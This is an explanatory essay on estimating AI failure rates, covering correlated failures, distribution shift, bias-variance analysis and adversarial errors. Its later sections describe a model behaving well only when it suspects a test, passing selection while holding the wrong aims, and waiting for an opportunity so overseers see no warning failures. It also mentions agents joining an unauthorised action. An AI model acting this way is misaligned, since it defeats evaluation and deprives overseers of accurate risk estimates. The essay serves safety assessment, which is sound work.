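Even a rare common cause can make safeguards far more likely to fail together. Suppose that in 1% of situations all ten safeguards fail together, and that in the rest each fails independently about 9.1% of the time. Each safeguard still fails 10% of the time, so testing them separately would give the same results as if their failures were fully independent. But the chance that all ten fail is now one in 100, which is 100 million times higher than it would be with independent failures. Dung and Mai compared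 seven alignment techniques with seven conditions that might defeat them, and tentatively concluded that many of the conditions would defeat several techniques at once.

Some of the best evidence on common causes comes from ordinary software. In *N-version programming*, several people write the same program separately, and a vote among the versions decides each output. Knight and Leveson describe the experiment that Butler and Finelli cited against assuming independence in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

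Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed on the same test about 127 times. This happened 1,255 times, and eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

One version from Virginia and one from California failed together 325 times, when independent failures would have coincided about twice, so shared teachers don't explain the result. Some of the shared faults came from misunderstanding the mathematics. For example, the program had to check whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student checked for only one of these angles. This fault made one version fail 231 tests and another fail 37, and the first version also failed all 37 of those.

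Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of describing it inaccurately. The programmers were students, which is an obvious objection, but the version by the most experienced real-time programmer among them also shared several faults with other versions.

Backups are still useful when their failures are dependent. In Knight and Leveson's data, an average version fails on about 700 tests in a million. If we pick three versions at random, two or more of them fail together on about 37 tests in a million. Even if every such coincidence defeated the vote, voting would remove about 95% of the failures. Assuming independence greatly exaggerates this benefit, because it implies only about one coincidence per million tests. Knight and Leveson similarly thought that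 more versions might achieve the required reliability, provided that engineers predict it with a model that allows for coincident errors.

### Shared mistakes among language models

Language models have made it easy to write many versions of a program, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that people have started to experiment with this. But different models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

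Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even after the researchers controlled for company. Using a second model as a check may therefore become less effective as models improve.

Developers may monitor a deployed model by having another model grade its answers. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same one. If the judge were similar to the deployed model, the measured failure rate would leave out the failures they share.

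Some of the agreement between models' wrong answers comes from the questions, since unrelated models also choose tempting wrong answers. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, adjust for this by checking how often other models' wrong answers coincide on the same question. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, pairs of models still shared more failures on average than this baseline implies.

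They also measured how different two models are by how little one model's text helps a program compress the other's. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, excess shared failure averaged 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. Developers could use this measure to choose a second model as a check, but its relation to excess shared failure is fairly weak, with a rank correlation of about −0.22 after adjusting for accuracy and similarity of meaning.

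*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) reports that when models answered a legal question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The vote did worse partly because the models' errors were correlated and partly because it included weaker models. If 15 models were each right only 70% of the time but erred independently, a majority of them would be right about 95% of the time.

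AI agents can also fail together because they influence one another. In August 2026, METR described an evaluation in which hundreds of agents joined a single unauthorised action, although the evaluation was supposed to keep them apart.

### Expectations from an outdated distribution

The earlier regression with a missing input was less accurate than it could have been, but its forecasts were right on average as long as the process stayed the same. Hendry (2005), in *Unpredictability and the Foundations of Economic Forecasting*, proves this in general for forecasts that use the expected value of an outcome given the available information.

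Hendry (2017), in *Imperfect Knowledge, Unpredictability and the Failures of Modern Macroeconomics*, explains a result that he and Mizon published in 2014, which limits this theorem. Let $f_t$ be the distribution of an outcome $y$ today, $f_{t+1}$ its distribution tomorrow, and $I$ the available information. A forecaster who knows today's distribution perfectly predicts the mean of $f_t$, but tomorrow's outcomes average the mean of $f_{t+1}$. The bias is

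$$\int y\,\big[f_{t+1}(y \mid I) - f_t(y \mid I)\big]\,dy.$$

The forecast's bias is zero if the distribution stays the same, but usually not if it changes. The forecaster could avoid the bias only by knowing tomorrow's distribution, which Hendry compares to having a crystal ball.

The same problem affects the *law of iterated expectations*, which lets a forecaster average the expected values for separate groups to get the overall expected value. When long documents became more common among the assistant's cases, averaging with the old weights still gave 0.2%, but the true rate was 0.5%. The forecast was biased even though the rate for each kind of document was exactly right.

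Hendry criticizes a family of economic models that assume people's expectations are right on average, but his conclusion also applies more broadly to what a training record shows. He argues that in a stationary world, a model would forecast roughly as well as it had fitted past data. His counterexample is a simple model of American output that predicted growth during the 2008–2009 recession, when output was falling sharply.

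Hendry distinguishes three kinds of unpredictability. *Intrinsic* unpredictability is chance within a known distribution, as in roulette. *Instance* unpredictability is chance within a known distribution with fat tails, where extreme outcomes are fairly common but nobody knows when the next will come. *Extrinsic* unpredictability comes from an unforeseen change in the distribution.

Hendry uses this distinction to explain why investment managers complained during the financial crisis of seeing several events in a row that were many standard deviations from the mean. For independent, normally distributed outcomes, the chance that three in a row are at least four standard deviations above the old mean is about three in 100 trillion if the mean hasn't changed, and one in eight if it has risen by four standard deviations. Anyone who sees such a run should conclude that the distribution has changed,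 even if a change had seemed unlikely.

One response is to treat the shifts themselves as random. A developer might assume that each month has a 1% chance of a shift that raises the failure rate from 0.2% to 2%. The chance of at least one such shift in a year is then about 11%. This turns extrinsic unpredictability into instance unpredictability, and the forecast reflects the uncertainty better than one that ignores shifts.

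The 1% is hard to justify. If the developer has seen no shift in 36 months, the 95% upper bound on the monthly chance is about 8%, which means up to a 63% chance of a shift within a year. Even that bound assumes that shifts occur independently and at a constant rate, so it still relies on a form of premise 4. The record also contains only the kinds of shift that have already happened. Hendry notes that many of the major changes of the past 150 years seemed impossible until they occurred, and he agrees with the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes that nobody can assign a reasonable probability to some events.

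### Faults that repeat

Most software faults aren't random. One of Knight and Leveson's students used the wrong variable in one place, which made the program fail on 1,297 of a million tests. Running the same tests again would produce the same 1,297 failures. The 0.13% failure rate came entirely from the random choice of tests.

The usual calculations still work for a deterministic program if its inputs are independent draws from one distribution, because the number of failures then follows a binomial distribution. The failure rate is a property of the program and the mix of inputs together.

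Language models add a second source of randomness because they usually sample their outputs. A failure rate of 0.2% could mean that every question has a 0.2% chance of failing, or that 0.2% of questions always fail. The table compares these two extremes.

| | Every question fails 0.2% of the time | 0.2% of questions always fail |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures when developers ask 10,000 questions once | 20 | 20 |
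| Repeated failures when they ask the 20 failed questions again | Usually none | 20 |
| Failure rate of a majority vote over three answers | 0.0012% | 0.2% |
| Chance that a user who asks one random question 1,000 times sees a failure | 86% | 0.2% |

Repeating the failed questions can distinguish these cases, which a test with one attempt per question can't do. This check takes little effort and also shows whether asking the model several times would help.

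Real models are somewhere between the extremes, and the *bias–variance decomposition* measures where. Write an answer to a multiple-choice question as a list $f$ with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. Let $y$ be the list for the correct answer, and $\bar f$ the average of $f$ over many runs of the same model. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert f - y\rVert^2 = \lVert \bar f - y\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert f - \bar f\rVert^2.$$

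The first term on the right is the squared bias, the error of the average answer. The second is the variance, which measures how much the answers differ from one another. With two options and a probability $p$ of choosing the wrong one, the squared bias is $2p^2$ and the variance is $2p(1-p)$, so the variance is a fraction $1-p$ of the total error. That fraction is 99.8% if the model fails 0.2% of the time on every question, and zero if it always fails on 0.2% of questions and never on the rest.

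### Whether models fail consistently

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this decomposition to ask how advanced AI systems will fail. A system that consistently pursues the wrong goal has high bias, while one that does something different each time has high variance. They call variance's share of total error *error-incoherence*. Their main measure for multiple-choice questions uses logarithmic loss, but they report similar results with squared error.

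The experiments covered Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025. The tasks were science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about risky behaviour, such as whether the model would resist disconnection. Most tasks used at least 30 answers per question.

On every kind of task, error-incoherence was higher on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions, but those questions also tend to be harder. To separate the two effects, Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each question into a shorter half and a longer half. The longer answers were about as accurate as the shorter ones but had higher error-incoherence. This controls for difficulty, but another possible explanation is that on some questions a long argument may be able to reach more of the available answers than a short one, whichever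 model writes it.

Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions. On the hardest questions they tended to have higher error-incoherence, though Hägele and colleagues describe that trend as noisy. They also trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that searches for the lowest point of a curved surface, and bias fell faster than variance as the networks grew. From these results, they predict that capable systems' failures on complex tasks will resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

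The essay *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that variance's share of the error does not measure the error's size. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be extremely "incoherent" but would almost always do what it was aiming to do. The formula above supports this objection. If a model's errors are independent from one run to the next, reducing its failure rate from 50% to 0.2% raises variance's share from 50% to 99.8%, even though its errors are no less consistent than before.

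The essay also argues that larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones in most of the experiments. It adds that the small networks that imitated an algorithm failed because they lacked ability, so their bias is poor evidence about systems with the wrong goals. In a reply, the researchers agreed with some of these points. They accepted that "coherence" was a confusing name and that some of their writing overstated the implications for alignment. The revised paper uses the narrower term "error-incoherence".

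*the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines at least three mechanisms with different causes and remedies. Kinne (2026), who founded a venture that sells a way to detect the problem, worries in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety* about a model whose outputs stay consistent but gradually stop matching reality. The bias term would register this change if the test used up-to-date correct answers. A test with old answers would miss it, which is the problem of concept drift again.

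The most useful result for estimating a failure rate comes from Hägele and colleagues, who averaged several o4-mini answers to the same question and found that the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. Repetition can therefore remove only the random part of the error. An agent that acts in the world often can't average over several attempts, because it can't undo the first one.

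Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks had clear correct answers. They expect that if developers train a model towards the wrong objective, bias will make up most of the error as the model becomes more capable. Their evidence therefore gives some support to treating errors as random on hard tasks with well-defined goals, but much less where training rewards the wrong behaviour.

### Errors that someone chooses

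Random tests are a poor guide to the failure rate when an attacker chooses the inputs. Suppose one input in 10 million makes the assistant reveal a customer's records. Random tests would almost certainly miss it, but for an attacker who knows the input, the failure rate is 100%.

A model could create a similar gap by behaving differently when it suspects a test. Suppose it misbehaves in 1% of cases when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it recognises 99% of test cases and never mistakes real use for a test, its measured failure rate will be 0.01%, a hundredth of the rate in use. A test of 10,000 cases would contain about one failure.

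In *Handling adversarial errors*, Christiano argues that developers should plan for errors at the worst possible times. Nobody can predict when a learning system will make mistakes, and no amount of training covers every situation. But developers can sometimes limit the total number of mistakes, and then design the system so that that many mistakes would do little harm whenever they occurred.

The limit comes from continued learning. In a simple version, a system gives each of many hypotheses a weight and follows the weighted majority. Suppose one hypothesis is always right and starts with a thousandth of the total weight. Whenever the system makes a mistake, hypotheses with at least half of the remaining weight were wrong, and feedback eliminates them. Ten mistakes would leave at most 1/1,024 of the original weight, which is less than the correct hypothesis alone holds. The system can therefore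 make at most nine mistakes, even if an adversary chooses every case.

This guarantee limits the number of mistakes only if the system learns from feedback. If people check a random 1% of decisions, the system learns only from those, so each mistake counted toward the limit represents about 100 bad decisions. If developers freeze the model at release, there is no limit, and the model may repeat the same error indefinitely.

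Feedback can also miss the decisions that matter. Christiano gives the example of a system that reports whether the number of primes up to 8,000 is odd or even. To check the answer, the system's trainers split the range in half, ask about each half, and test whether the answers are consistent. They then repeat this on one half, chosen at random, until one number is left for a person to check. If the system wrongly treats 1 as a prime, all its answers are consistent, but its answer for the full range is wrong. The person has about a one in 8,000 chance of checking the number 1, so the system would give the wrong answer about 8,000 times, on average, before anyone corrected it.

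Christiano also describes how errors might come at the worst time. Training selects models that do well, and a model might do well because it has the intended aims or because it "recognises" that doing well is how it survives selection. In the second case, it may behave differently once the selection stops. Suppose an assessor assigns 99% probability to the first explanation and 1% to the second. Both predict perfect behaviour in every test, so after a million perfect tests the probabilities are still 99% and 1%.

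Christiano's answer is to keep applying feedback after release. If a model with the wrong aims misbehaves, correction makes it less likely to do so again, and models that behave as intended gradually prevail. The objection is that a chance to do serious harm is itself a distribution shift, because cases in which a model could gain nothing by misbehaving aren't a representative sample of those in which it could. The first mistake after such a shift may also do irreversible damage, which a limit of nine mistakes would not prevent. Christiano's argument, like his argument for low-stakes retraining, therefore works best for errors that people can correct afterwards.

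Continued feedback might still deter a model from misbehaving, because correction would follow quickly. But if the model responds by waiting for a better opportunity, its developers won't see the small, recoverable failures that could have warned them.

Random checks of real use solve much of the problem for everyday failures. If graders choose cases at random after the model has answered, the model can't behave better on the cases they will grade. The rate they measure then applies to current use, including attacks already under way, but not to attacks nobody has tried yet or opportunities to misbehave that haven't arisen.

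### Probability as a degree of belief

People can still give a probability when the mechanism isn't random, but it means something different. "The assistant fails on 0.2% of cases" states a *frequency*, which anyone can check by counting failures. "There is a 1% chance that this model would misuse a serious opportunity" is about a single model that either would or wouldn't, so the 1% is a *degree of belief*, a measure of how uncertain an assessor is given the evidence.

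Averaging over the possibility of a hidden fault can produce misleading forecasts. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that an assistant will keep its failure rate of 0.2%, and gives a 1% probability to a hidden fault that will make every answer wrong. The expected number of failures in a million cases is then about 12,000. But the assessor believes the total will be either about 2,000 or a million, not anything close to 12,000. The expected value may still be useful for setting an insurance premium or deciding whether to release the assistant.

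Some critics would reject such numbers altogether. If Hendry is right that some events have no reasonable probability, the assessor's 1% may be false precision. Butler and Finelli similarly conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that subjective arguments for independence between programs are too weak to justify assuming it. These are good reasons to distrust an estimate unsupported by evidence. But a developer who refuses to give an estimate must still decide whether to release the model, and that decision depends on how likely the developer thinks a disaster is.

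Evidence changes a degree of belief only if it is more likely under one explanation than under the other. A million passed tests don't change it if a pass is equally likely under both. An inspection of the model's internal workings might. Suppose an inspection raises an alarm for 80% of models that would misuse a serious opportunity and 5% of models that wouldn't. The assessor's 1% degree of belief that the model would misuse such an opportunity then falls to about 0.2% if there is no alarm and rises to about 14% if there is one.

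The 80% and 5% figures are also frequencies, but across models instead of cases. To estimate them, researchers would have to inspect many models whose tendencies they already know and that resemble the one the developer wants to release.
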